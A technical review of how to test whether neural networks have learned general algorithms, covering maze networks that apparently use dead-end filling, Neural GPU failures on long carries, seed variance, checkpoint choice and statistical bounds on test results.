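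Per-cell accuracy can be high even for a useless answer. In a 59×59 maze, a route through 300 cells covers 599 of the 3,481 squares, counting the gaps between cells. A network that marked no route at all would still get 83% of the squares right. Its exact-match score would be zero, so exact match is the better main score for a test of general procedures. But a route with one wrong square would also score zero on exact match, so a report needs both scores.

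Comparing node scores with whole-graph scores also shows how the errors are distributed. If a network gets each node right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole graph of n nodes right with probability p^n. The table applies this to the 32-node test graphs. Its last column was calculated for this report from the published node scores.

| Algorithm | Nodes correct (%) | Whole graphs correct (%) | Expected with independent errors (%) |
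|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Shortest paths (Bellman-Ford) | 99.57 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 95.33 | 53.2 | 21.6 |
| Strongly connected components | 94.18 | 64.4 | 14.7 |
| Depth-first search | 81.76 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The errors look isolated in the first two tasks but cluster in certain graphs in the other three. For strongly connected components, the networks solve almost two thirds of the graphs completely and get about five nodes wrong in each of the rest. When errors cluster like this, an experimenter should look for what the failed graphs have in common.

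### Falling accuracy at a constant error rate

A network that is equally reliable at every step will still score lower on larger instances, because they require more steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability that every step succeeds is 90.5% for 100 steps (0.999^100), 36.8% for 1,000 steps and below 0.01% for 10,000 steps. On a graph, the network appears to stop following the algorithm somewhere beyond 100 steps, although its error rate per step never changes.

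The experimenter should therefore compare the observed curve with this baseline before calling the decline a collapse. If a network solves a share A₁ of instances of size n₁, a constant error rate predicts that at size n₂ it will solve

A₂ = A₁^(n₂/n₁)

The best maze networks of Bansal and colleagues solved 99.88% of 13×13 mazes, which have 169 squares. For 59×59 mazes, the formula predicts 97.6%, and the networks solved 97.3%. For 201×201 mazes, which have 40,401 squares, it predicts 75%, and they solved 74 out of 100. The close agreement is partly luck. The networks' accuracy at 13×13 varied slightly, and this variation alone gives predictions from about 67% to 85% for the largest mazes. But a constant error rate can explain the decline to 74%.

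The number of wrong pixels per maze also fits this explanation. If wrong pixels occurred independently, at a rate that left 74 of 100 mazes perfect, about 22 mazes would have one wrong pixel and about four would have more. The actual numbers were 20 and six. No maze had more than seven wrong pixels, so per-pixel accuracy was at least 99.9996%.

By contrast, the accuracy of the network trained with a penalty on running time did collapse. The network solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, so the formula predicts that it would solve about 81% of 59×59 mazes, but it solved none.

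The size n should count the places where an error can occur, such as squares, digits or steps along the path. If n varies between test instances, the experimenter should compute p^n for each instance and average the results. For example, if half the instances take 100 steps and half take 1,900, a network that is 99.9% reliable per step solves 53% of them, whereas a calculation from the average of 1,000 steps would give 37%. Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against n also helps, because the line is straight if the error rate is constant and bends downward if the error rate rises with size.

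Agreement with the baseline does not prove that a network has learned a general procedure, because a heuristic that chooses wrongly at a fixed share of junctions produces the same curve. The kinds of errors give further evidence. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind RASP-L, trained transformers to add numbers with up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100 digits. In their best setup, excluding two runs with accuracy near zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit. Mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits and were about as common with a carry as without one, as expected from random slips. With other positional encodings, the networks often failed to find where the addition starts or ends and stopped writing too early, which is a systematic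 fault.

Exact match can also make gradual learning look sudden. As per-digit accuracy rises from 95% to 99% and then 99.9%, exact-match accuracy on 100 digits goes from 0.6% to 37% to 90%. Some of Zhou and colleagues' networks suddenly became much more accurate on long sums while their accuracy on short ones stayed the same. Per-digit scores would help show whether these networks had learned a new method or gradually become more precise.

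### Differences between training runs

Training involves random choices, mainly of the initial weights and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so experimenters can repeat a run exactly or change only the seed.

Seeds made a large difference in early work on the Neural GPU, a recurrent convolutional network that runs for more steps on longer inputs. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reports results for each version of the network on 13 tasks, with about 15 seeds per task. A run was successful if its error rate was below 1%, and an answer with even one wrong bit counted as an error. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for networks with 128 filters.

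| Version | Training data | Longer test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99 | 53 |
| Without dropout | 100 | 46 |
| With batch normalization | 100 | 24 |
| Same weights in every layer from the start | 77 | 62 |

Almost every standard run fitted the training data, but only about half extrapolated. Batch normalization, which rescales values by their averages over a batch of examples, made no visible difference in training but more than halved the share of runs that extrapolated. The version hardest to train extrapolated most often. Doubling the standard network to 256 filters left the share of its runs that extrapolated at 53%.

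Most changes to the network raised the share by no more than 10 percentage points, which is why Price and colleagues needed so many runs. With 195 runs, the standard error of a share near 50% is at most 3.6 points. With 15 runs on a single task, it is about 13 points, so chance could easily hide or mimic a 10-point improvement.

Transformers vary as much. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on addition with the same data in the same order but different initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums differed widely. They also combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Results often changed with the data order for the same initial weights, although some initial weights did well with nearly any order. Increasing the network from 25 million to 268 million weights did not noticeably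 reduce the variation.

The study's best-known result, over 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, comes from the best of ten runs. It shows that training can produce a network that adds numbers two and a half times as long as those it trained on, but not that it usually does. If each run has a one in five chance of succeeding, ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success. Ruoss and colleagues used 30 runs in their comparison of positional encodings. With that many, a method that works one time in 20 has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

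Gatmiry and colleagues measured the success rate for sorting, with 100 seeds per condition. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size (0.01), 26% of the networks learned the method that works on longer lists. Raising the second layer's initial scale to 0.013 increased the share to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. The share also rose from almost none to a majority as the range of numbers to sort grew from 64 to 512. The success rate therefore depends on the whole training setup, and a small change in one setting can reverse the result.

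Few experimenters can run 100 seeds, but three are often too few. If the true success rate is 26%, three runs have a 41% chance of all failing, and ten runs have a 5% chance. An average can also mislead. If a quarter of the networks score 100% and the rest score zero, the average is 25%, which no network scored. It is better to plot every run and state how many passed a threshold fixed in advance.

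Leaving out failed runs also affects the average. Bansal and colleagues excluded networks with training accuracy below 99%, which removed one in five maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. This filter is legitimate because it uses no test results, and they report it openly. But the 97.3% average on 59×59 mazes covers only the runs in which training succeeded. If every excluded run had scored zero, the average over all runs would be about 78%.

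### Which version of the network to test

A training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Experimenters usually test the checkpoint that scores best on a validation set of held-out instances like those in training. This works poorly when many checkpoints score 100%.

Mahdavi and colleagues found this problem throughout CLRS-30. On articulation points, for example, architectures with perfect validation scores reached 69% and 88% on larger graphs. On the Bridges task, a network's accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to above 90% after its validation accuracy was already almost perfect. Stopping at the first perfect validation score could therefore have led to a reported failure where longer training would have produced a success. Mahdavi and colleagues also trained several networks from the same initial weights to find the order of multiplying matrices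 that takes the fewest operations. All reached 99.5% at the training size, but on larger instances some scored about 60% and others about 80%.

Choosing the checkpoint that does best on large instances makes those instances part of training, because they help determine the final weights even though they never enter the loss. The chosen network may really be better, and if so, new instances of the same size would confirm it. But its score no longer shows that small instances were enough to produce a network that solves large ones. The same applies to choosing a seed, a learning rate or an initial scale by performance on large instances.

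Another option is to choose the checkpoint by a fixed rule that uses only instances of training size. For their experiments on strings of up to 51 symbols, Zhu and Chiang checked each network every 500 updates on 1,000 examples of length 51. They stopped after three perfect scores in a row, or after 30,000 updates. Before testing on longer strings, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, breaking ties by lowest loss and then by earliest checkpoint. Such a rule may stop training too early. On a task like Bridges, it could select a network that would have extrapolated well with more training. Testing the last checkpoint after a fixed, large number of updates avoids this, but performance on large instances can also decline late in training.

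Another option is a separate validation set of intermediate size. An experimenter could train on 9×9 mazes, choose the checkpoint on 33×33 mazes and test on 59×59 mazes. The result would support a weaker claim, because the checkpoint was chosen for how well it handles mazes already larger than those in training. The test mazes have 36 times as many cells as the training mazes, but only about three times as many as the validation mazes, and only that threefold increase played no part in the choice. Smaller validation mazes would leave a larger gap between validation and test sizes but might not distinguish the candidates. At 13×13, Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall scored almost the same with and without progressive loss, although the two versions were 15 points apart at 59×59. Even 33×33 mazes would not have exposed the network with the running-time penalty.

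Keeping intermediate instances for validation also means not training on them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on up to 40 digits could add 100-digit numbers, but those trained on up to 30 digits could only add numbers of up to 45 digits. Reserving sums of 31 to 40 digits for choosing checkpoints could therefore remove most of the ability to add longer numbers that the experimenter hoped to measure.

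In some tasks, unusual small instances can replace those of intermediate size. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, for example, validating on lists of 16 consecutive integers in random order would have picked out the right sorting networks without any longer lists. This requires knowing the weakness in advance, and the weakness depends on the task.

Whatever rule selects the checkpoint, a plot of accuracy on large instances at every checkpoint shows how much the choice affects the score. The experimenter can make this plot after the main test, as long as it does not change which checkpoint is used for the main score.

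### How many instances and how many seeds

A perfect score on a small test set is compatible with a noticeable failure rate. If a network fails on a share f of all instances, it passes n random ones in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n successes leave open at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The formula applies to seeds as well as instances.

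| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 14 |
| 32 | 9 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

The standard CLRS-30 test set has 32 instances per task, so even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9%. Mahdavi and colleagues used 1,000 graphs for their tests of size and density. DT-Net, the maze network that Knutson and colleagues studied, solved all 100 mazes at each size up to 99×99, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3% at each size. It solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 82% for its success rate.

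Counting nodes or pixels instead of instances does not solve the problem. Thirty-two graphs with 64 nodes each give 2,048 node scores, but one early mistake in a depth-first search can cause errors at many later nodes, so the number of independent observations may be closer to 32 than to 2,048. These bounds also apply only to instances from the same generator. A thousand random sums contain almost no long chains of carries, on which Neural GPUs often fail.

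Testing on more instances makes one network's score more precise but doesn't reveal how often training produces such a network. Zhu and Chiang tested each of 20 networks on the same 1,000 strings and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the networks with replacement. Their improved lookup network averaged 85.1% on strings of 511 symbols, with a 95% interval from 80.2% to 90.1%. The limited number of strings would account for only about two points in either direction, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between seeds.

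How to divide limited computation between test instances and training seeds depends on the claim. If the claim is about one network, such as one whose internals a researcher wants to study, the computation should go to testing that network on more instances. More seeds are usually more useful for a claim about an architecture or a training method. When runs either succeed or fail almost completely, 20 or 30 large instances are enough to tell whether a network succeeds, and the computation saved can be used for more training runs.

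## What a pass shows: simple rules that also work on larger instances

A network can solve every large instance in a fair test by using a much simpler rule than the procedure the experimenter intended. The maze network of Bansal and colleagues appears to work by closing off dead ends. The Neural GPU adds long random numbers almost perfectly but makes errors when a carry has to pass through many digits.

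### Dead-end filling by hand

Dead-end filling repeatedly closes every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. The cells that stay open form the solution. In the diagram of a nine-cell perfect maze, lines mark open passages, A is the start and I is the goal.

```
A - B - C
    |
D - E   F
|   |   |
G   H - I
```

In the first round, C, F and G have one open neighbour each, so all three close. D then has only one open neighbour, E, so it closes in the second round. In the third round, B, E and H each have two open neighbours, and nothing changes. The cells still open are A, B, E, H and I, which form the route.

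Repeatedly closing dead ends other than the start and the goal works on every perfect maze, whatever its size. A cell with a single neighbour cannot lie between two other cells, so closing it never cuts the route. After each closure, the open cells still form a connected maze without loops. The procedure stops when only the start and the goal are dead ends, and a loop-free maze with only two dead ends is a single corridor.

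Closing dead ends only requires counting each cell's open neighbours, which suits a convolutional network. Larger mazes need more rounds because a dead-end branch closes one cell at a time. In Bansal and colleagues' network, information travels about one cell per iteration, so the network could close about one cell per branch in each iteration.

Now suppose that someone removes the wall between G and H.

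```
A - B - C
    |
D - E   F
|   |   |
G - H - I
```

C and F close as before. But G now has two open neighbours, D and H, and D has two, E and G, so neither becomes a dead end. The procedure stops with seven cells open, the five cells of the shortest route plus D and G. Breadth-first search reaches H directly from E before it could through D and G, so it returns the correct five cells.

Dead-end filling never closes a cell in a loop, because each one has two neighbours in the loop. A shortest route never contains a whole loop, so the method gives a wrong answer on every maze that has one. Even if the loop connects to a side corridor far from the route, both the loop and the corridor leading to it stay open.

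### Signs of dead-end filling in trained networks

The first sign that a maze network might work this way came from its intermediate outputs. The FAR AI researcher looking for a mesa-optimizer in 2023 trained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9×9 mazes and ran it on a 33×33 maze, then plotted how strongly its output favoured marking each pixel after each of 40 iterations.

Obvious dead ends turned negative, the start and the goal turned positive, and both signals spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spread seemed to pause until signals had arrived from all but one of the branches. The signal that then continued into the last branch was positive if any of them was positive and negative otherwise. The pause always ends, because a maze without loops is a tree. The researcher learned that this procedure already had a name only after working it out.

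The researcher also suggested that progressive loss might favour dead-end filling, because this training method rewards procedures that finish quickly. Dead-end filling works on all parts of the maze at once, whereas tracing a path from the start must go step by step.

The researcher considered the network a learned optimizer, though one with a very narrow range of goals, because it can connect any two points. But the two points are part of the input image, so moving them changes the problem rather than an objective inside the network. The researcher's interpretation is also based on plots of a single maze.

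Other networks trained on mazes show similar patterns. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a recurrent network whose internal state seemed to settle first at the dead ends and then closer and closer to the route, including on a 61×61 maze. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* uses a grid of identical cells that repeatedly update from their immediate neighbours. Activity spreads through the corridors in parallel, then waves travel back and switch off the dead-end paths. With only about 10,000 weights and 13,000 iterations, this network solved all of its 201×201 test mazes. A separate network with 41,000 weights, trained for mazes with more than one possible route, solved 87% of one version of the benchmark and 95% of another in a single run.

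In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 weights on Maze-Unique, the benchmark of 30×30 perfect mazes. It solved every test maze after 0.13 seconds of training. In the same comparison, the 27-million-weight HRM took about seven hours to train and solved 40% on average, with large differences between seeds.

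The model of Hoover and colleagues has an energy, a number that depends on which cells it marks as part of the route. It starts with all open cells marked and changes one cell at a time to lower the energy. A simplified version with made-up weights shows how this can produce dead-end filling:

energy = 3 × (marked cells) − 2 × (pairs of neighbouring cells that are both marked)

Unmarking a cell with d marked neighbours changes the energy by 2d − 3. For a dead end, d is 1 and the energy falls by 1, so the cell loses its mark. For a cell in the middle of a corridor, d is 2 and the energy would rise by 1, so the cell keeps its mark. In a loop, every cell has at least two marked neighbours, so the whole loop stays marked. Hoover and colleagues report that their learned weights also describe dead-end pruning.

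The test mazes were the same size as the training mazes, so the result does not show extrapolation. But it does show that a network can solve perfect mazes by learning only a few weights, which it applies to every cell. The rule those weights describe works on a perfect maze of any size. Hoover and colleagues themselves warn that high scores on such easily solved benchmarks do not predict success on harder tasks.

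### Testing the rule with loops

Knutson and colleagues tested the dead-end reading by changing properties of the mazes other than size. DT-Net, the strongest maze network of Bansal and colleagues, had trained only on perfect mazes in which the start had exactly one open neighbour. It solved every test maze of this kind up to 99×99, so varying only the size would have revealed no failures in this range.

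The researchers then added loops by opening each remaining wall between cells with a probability p. A 9×9 maze has 25 cells and 40 places where a passage could connect two neighbours. A perfect maze uses 24 of these, which leaves 16 walls. Every extra opening creates a loop, so the share of mazes that remain free of loops is

(1 − p)^16

Dead-end filling solves exactly these mazes, so its accuracy would be 85% at p = 0.01, 44% at p = 0.05 and 19% at p = 0.1. DT-Net's accuracy also fell steeply as soon as p rose above zero, and running it for longer did not help. In the examples Knutson and colleagues show, its answers still contained the loops, as those from dead-end filling would.

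To measure the resemblance, they wrote an ordinary dead-end filling program and ran it on about 143,000 mazes with various sizes and values of p. DT-Net's output matched the program's on 98.8% of them, including mazes that both got wrong.

The shared errors are the strongest part of this evidence. On perfect mazes, every correct procedure marks the same cells, so agreement there cannot distinguish dead-end filling from breadth-first search. On mazes with loops, there are many ways to be wrong, so a network using an unrelated procedure would be very unlikely to make the same mistake as the program, pixel for pixel, on thousands of mazes.

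PI-Net, the path-independent network they also tested, matched the program far less often. Its outputs usually looked like those of dead-end filling with some stretches missing, and a few missing pixels are enough to break an exact match. An exact comparison can therefore hide a resemblance, just as exact-match accuracy counts a nearly correct route as wrong.

### Why DT-Net is not an exact match

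Knutson and colleagues also let the mazes start at any cell, including cells with two or more open neighbours. DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. These mazes had no loops and were no larger than those in training.

Dead-end filling would have solved all of them, because it never closes the start, however many open neighbours the start has. In the first diagram, suppose that the start is E, which has three open neighbours, and the goal is still I. A, C, F and G close in the first round and B and D in the second, which leaves E, H and I. So DT-Net disagreed with dead-end filling on every maze of this kind that it failed, and its agreement with the program on these 9×9 mazes was only 72%. Knutson and colleagues limit their claim that DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling to mazes where the start is a dead end, and the 98.8% figure supports that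 limited claim.

DT-Net's 72% accuracy includes some mazes where the start was a dead end by chance, so it understates the problem. If a tenth of the mazes started at a dead end and DT-Net solved all of those, its accuracy on the others was about 69%. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of open neighbours at the start increased.

The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew. If DT-Net had made these errors at a constant rate per cell, its accuracy would have fallen from 72% on 25 cells to less than 0.001% (0.72^36) on 900 cells. A failure rate that does not depend on size suggests a fault at one place in the maze, and the start is the most likely place. Knutson and colleagues note that the mistakes on 9×9 mazes were often in the start cell or right next to it, although some outputs lacked large parts of the route.

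The cause may lie in the training mazes. When the start has only one open neighbour, that neighbour is always on the route, so a network can mark it without checking anything else. With three open neighbours, the same shortcut marks at least two wrong cells. The FAR AI researcher saw a positive signal spreading from the start, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

An experimenter could test for the shortcut by swapping the colours of the start and goal in mazes where the start has several open neighbours and the goal has one. The correct route stays the same. If DT-Net's accuracy returned to nearly 100%, the fault would lie in how it treats cells next to the start; otherwise, the cause would have to be something else.

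### Adding loops to the training mazes

If a network fails on loops because it never trained on any, adding loops to its training mazes might help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different values of p, using 90,000 mazes each time. They trained DT-Net, IT-Net (a simpler relative of PI-Net), and a 30-layer feed-forward network. They then tested each network on mazes with many sizes and values of p, using 1,000 mazes for each combination.

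Increasing p from 0 to 0.01 improved overall accuracy by a surprisingly large amount, especially for DT-Net. At p = 0.01, about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop, or some 13,000 of the 90,000 training mazes. This changes the training set only slightly, but it adds thousands of mazes on which dead-end filling gives the wrong answer.

As p increased further, overall accuracy kept rising, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. When trained only on perfect mazes, DT-Net solved every larger perfect maze it was tested on. Networks trained on mazes with loops did worse the more the test mazes differed from the training mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not identify any algorithm that matched these networks' outputs.

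A likely reason is that loops make the task harder in a way that depends on size. To choose the shorter way around a loop, a network has to compare two lengths, for example by tracking distances or which signal arrives first. No loop in a 5×5 grid of cells has more than 24 cells, so a network can fit the training mazes with a comparison that works only over short distances. Dead-end filling doesn't require this comparison. Retraining may therefore have replaced dead-end filling, which is wrong on loops but works at any size, with a rule that handles loops only at about the training size.

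Part of the decline may also come from how the test mazes were built. The same p produces far more loops in a larger maze, because there are more walls to open. With p = 0.1, a 9×9 maze has 1.6 extra openings on average and a 59×59 maze has 84. A network that handles 99% of openings correctly would solve about 98% of the small mazes and 43% of the large ones, although it is equally reliable at each opening. Keeping the number of loops fixed while the maze grows would separate the effect of maze size from the effect of more loops.

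The experiment is weak evidence of how often training gives this result, because Knutson and colleagues tried many settings and chose the best-performing networks as representative examples, and results can vary widely between seeds. Still, DT-Net and IT-Net showed the same trade-off despite their different designs and training methods.

### Which rivals a larger maze rules out

The table compares four procedures for finding the shortest route, and its last row gives DT-Net's results. Greedy movement always takes the open passage that leads most directly towards the goal and never turns back. Wall following follows the wall on one side until it reaches the goal, then deletes from its route everything between two visits to the same cell. An open start is a starting cell with several open neighbours.

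| Procedure | Small perfect maze | Large perfect maze | Small perfect maze, open start | Loop on the route | Loop off the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy movement | Sometimes right | Almost always wrong | Sometimes right | Sometimes right | Sometimes right |
| Wall following | Right | Right | Right | Right, too long, or never arrives | Right |
| Dead-end filling | Right | Right | Right | Wrong, loop stays in | Wrong, loop stays in |
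| Breadth-first search | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| DT-Net | Right | Right up to 99×99 | 72% right | Usually as dead-end filling | Usually as dead-end filling |

Testing on larger mazes rules out only greedy movement, which can take a wrong turn at more junctions on a longer route. The other three procedures solve perfect mazes of any size.

Mazes with loops distinguish the remaining three procedures. In the second diagram, a right-hand wall follower goes from A through B, E, D, G and H to I, taking six steps instead of four. A left-hand wall follower enters C, turns back and then finds the shortest route. Breadth-first search always finds the shortest route, and dead-end filling marks both ways around the loop. One well-chosen nine-cell maze can therefore reveal more about the procedure than thousands of 99×99 mazes without loops.

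Intermediate outputs can also distinguish the procedures when their final answers agree. Wall following moves cell by cell from the start, whereas dead-end filling closes branches all over the maze at once, which is the pattern in the FAR AI researcher's plots.

Testing on a different type of maze does not always rule out the possibility that a network has learned only a simple rule. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a network trained on 30×30 mazes found a valid route in all 1,000 test mazes of the same size, and an optimal one in 99.4% of them. The test mazes came from a different type of generator and had other wall densities and corridor shapes, so the result is good evidence that the network does not depend on the corridor shapes of its training mazes. But the generator, a randomized version of Prim's algorithm, normally produces perfect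 mazes, on which wall following and dead-end filling would have scored 100%.

### The Neural GPU and long carries

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced the Neural GPU and trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. Their best networks added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without any errors in testing. An LSTM with attention, trained on the same sums, got none right at 100 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever concluded that the Neural GPU had learned an algorithm that generalizes perfectly, at least as far as they could test. They also reported that usually only a few of their 729 training runs produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits.

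A year later, networks trained by Price and colleagues had similar success on random inputs, getting more than 99% of 100-digit sums right. But they typically failed on binary sums in which a carry had to travel more than about 20 places.

For example, 0111 + 0001 = 1000 in binary. The two ones on the right produce a carry, which then passes through two more places before it stops. A carry passes through a place if one of the two bits is 1 and the other is 0, which happens half the time with random bits. The probability that a carry travels through k places in a row is therefore

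(1/2)^k = 2^(−k)

For k = 20, this is about one in a million. A place produces a new carry of its own when both bits are 1, which has a probability of 1/4. With n bits, there are n − k places from which a carry could travel through k more, so the expected number of such carries in one sum is

(n − k) × 1/4 × 2^(−k)

The table applies this formula. "Typical longest carry" is the approximate length of which one sum contains one carry on average.

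| Bits in each number | Typical longest carry | Sums in which a carry travels 20 places or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 places | None |
| 100 | 5 places | About 1 in 52,000 |
| 2,000 | 9 places | About 1 in 2,100 |
| 4.2 million | 20 places | About 63% |

Going from 20 to 2,000 bits makes the numbers 100 times as long but adds only about seven places to the typical longest carry, so longer random sums are hardly any harder in terms of carry length, which is what matters here. A test of 1,000 random sums with 100 bits has only about a 2% chance of containing even one carry of 20 places. At 2,000 bits, the chance is still only about 38%, so a network that always fails on such carries could still get a perfect score.

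In decimal addition, a carry passes through a place only if the two digits add up to 9, which has a probability of 1/10. Long carries are even rarer, and most of the networks became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than six places. The Neural GPU runs for enough steps to pass a carry through the whole number, so too little computation does not explain these failures.

Price and colleagues included sums with long carries in the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel more than 20 places. The trained network usually handled carries of 20 places but not carries of 30, which means it had learned to pass carries only over about the distances it trained on.

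A few training runs did much better. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. That length was between seven and nine digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with the best network reaching 112. They estimated very roughly that it would take 200 million runs to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits by trying different seeds. Kaiser and Sutskever's best networks may have belonged to the better group, but scores on random sums cannot confirm this.

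One of the multiplication networks made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers and correctly computed 2 × 2 = 4. But when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it (000…002 × 000…002), the network produced a run of wrong digits in the middle of the answer. It got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right in the same format. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way.

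A random 100-digit number has a 10^(−99) chance of starting with 99 zeros, so a random test would almost certainly never include such a number. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different pairs with leading zeros, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed these errors. But all the networks consistently failed on problems that required long carries. The errors with leading zeros therefore seem to depend on the individual training run, while the carry errors suggest a limit in what all the networks learned.

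An experimenter can expose this limit by building sums with a chosen carry length instead of drawing them at random. In binary, a carry travels exactly k places if both numbers have a 1 at some place, exactly one has a 1 at each of the next k places to the left, and both have a 0 at the place after that. The experimenter chooses at random which number gets the 1 at each of those k places, and all the other bits can be random. With the same number of sums for every k, a plot of accuracy against k would show a sharp fall that a plot of accuracy against length hides.

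The maze network has a comparable weakness, but it is easier to find because almost any maze with a loop exposes it. An experimenter only has to think of adding a loop. In the Bridges task, the graph generator produced dangling chains that hid a faulty rule in a similar way.

### Whether dead-end filling is the right answer

Defenders of DT-Net can reply that it learned a correct algorithm, because it trained on perfect mazes and dead-end filling solves every perfect maze. The training set doesn't distinguish "mark the only route" from "mark the shortest route", so there is no reason to expect the network to find the shortest route when there are several. On this view, the size test ruled out stored answers and greedy movement, and correctly indicated that the network had learned something that works on mazes far larger than 9×9.

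Much of this is right. Dead-end filling is a general procedure for solving perfect mazes, which have no loops. Testing a dead-end-filling network on mazes with loops is a bit like teaching someone to add whole numbers and then testing them on fractions. The person does fail the test, but that does not show that they never learned to add.

The open starts are a problem for this defence, because DT-Net failed on 28% of those 9×9 mazes although they were perfect. A defender can answer that the start was always a dead end in training, so such mazes are not part of the task either. But if defenders exclude every instance a network fails on, any network can score 100%. Knutson and colleagues concede that it is unclear what it means to learn an algorithm and which changes to the test data are reasonable. Experimenters can limit the dispute by writing down before the test which instances belong to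 the task and which procedure would count as correct.

The reply also supports a narrower claim than people often want to make, which is that DT-Net has a procedure for perfect mazes with dead-end starts and that this procedure worked up to 99×99. It does not show that DT-Net finds shortest paths or searches among alternatives. If a building has several corridors between the same rooms, a network that marks all of them would not help someone find the shortest route.

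Knutson and colleagues connect the failures to goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable on new inputs but pursues an unintended goal. They suggest that networks like DT-Net may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. DT-Net's behaviour fits the comparison. On a maze with a loop, it competently removes the dead ends, although the task is to find the shortest route, much as Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent skillfully reaches a red object instead of a door. But dead-end filling does not require representing a goal, so the failures aren't evidence that DT-Net represents one.

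DT-Net seems to have learned a nearly correct procedure for a narrower task than some people assumed. The typical Neural GPU, however, learned an incorrect procedure for the task it was given. Addition has a definite answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs that produce a carry across 30 places, so a rule that loses long carries is only a heuristic, even if it is right on more than 99% of random sums.

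## What a failure shows: procedures with limits, and the dispute over language models

A network can learn a correct procedure and still fail on large instances because it runs out of layers, numerical precision or room for its output. Such a failure is weak evidence about what the network learned. Suppose a procedure and a heuristic are equally likely at first, and the test instances are too large for the network to finish even with the right procedure. If the heuristic would pass 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the network learned the procedure from 50% to only 51%.

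### Limits of depth, precision and output

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a depth limit in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks receive a table showing which nodes of a graph share an edge, and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. The researchers prove that, for a simplified transformer with L layers, some choice of weights gives perfect answers whenever connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart.

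The number 3 comes from how attention combines information. Suppose each node has information about all nodes within r steps. In the next layer, attention can link two nodes whose ranges overlap, which may be up to 2r steps apart. The second node then passes on its information, which extends r steps further. The range therefore triples with each layer, from 1 step in the input to 3, 9 and 27. The researchers also prove that no set of non-negative weights does better, because an L-layer network always fails on some graph with a distance of 3^L + 1.

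Trained networks failed at the distances the theory predicts. Two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable on pairs farther apart. Three-layer networks became unreliable beyond 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-step limit.

Precision can run out in a similar way. Suppose a network keeps a running count in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. This format can represent every whole number up to 256 but only even numbers just above that. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the count never gets higher. A 32-bit format would raise the limit to about 16.8 million without changing the weights.

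A limit on output length also limits how long a solution a model can write out. If each move in a puzzle takes 10 tokens and the model can write 64,000 tokens, it cannot list a solution with more than 6,400 moves.

### Telling a limit from a heuristic

An experimenter can look for four differences.

| Observation | If a resource runs out | If the network uses a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Where accuracy drops | At a size that follows from the resource | Where misleading instances become common |
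| Unusual instances below that size | Solved | Often failed |
| Partial answers | Correct up to the limit | Wrong in places unrelated to the limit |
| More of the resource | The break moves by a predictable amount | Little change |

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows why the second row is needed. They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They then tested the networks on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Connected nodes in these graphs are at most 9 steps apart, a distance two layers can handle, but the networks got almost none of the graphs entirely right. The networks also failed on two separate cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other), where connected nodes are only one step apart. Adding layers did not help.

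The theory suggests that such networks partly rely on node degree, the number of edges at each node. In random graphs, two nodes with many edges are usually connected, so predicting a connection between them is often right. In a graph made of two separate cliques, all the nodes have many edges, but half of them are unreachable from the other half.

Training graphs with distances beyond the network's limit encourage the degree heuristic. When two connected nodes are 12 steps apart, a two-layer network cannot find the path, and only the heuristic can reduce its error. Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with distances above 9, and the same kind of transformer then solved the two-chain graphs. Leaving in a small share of the longer-distance graphs did no harm. But networks trained only on distances well below their limit failed on longer chains.

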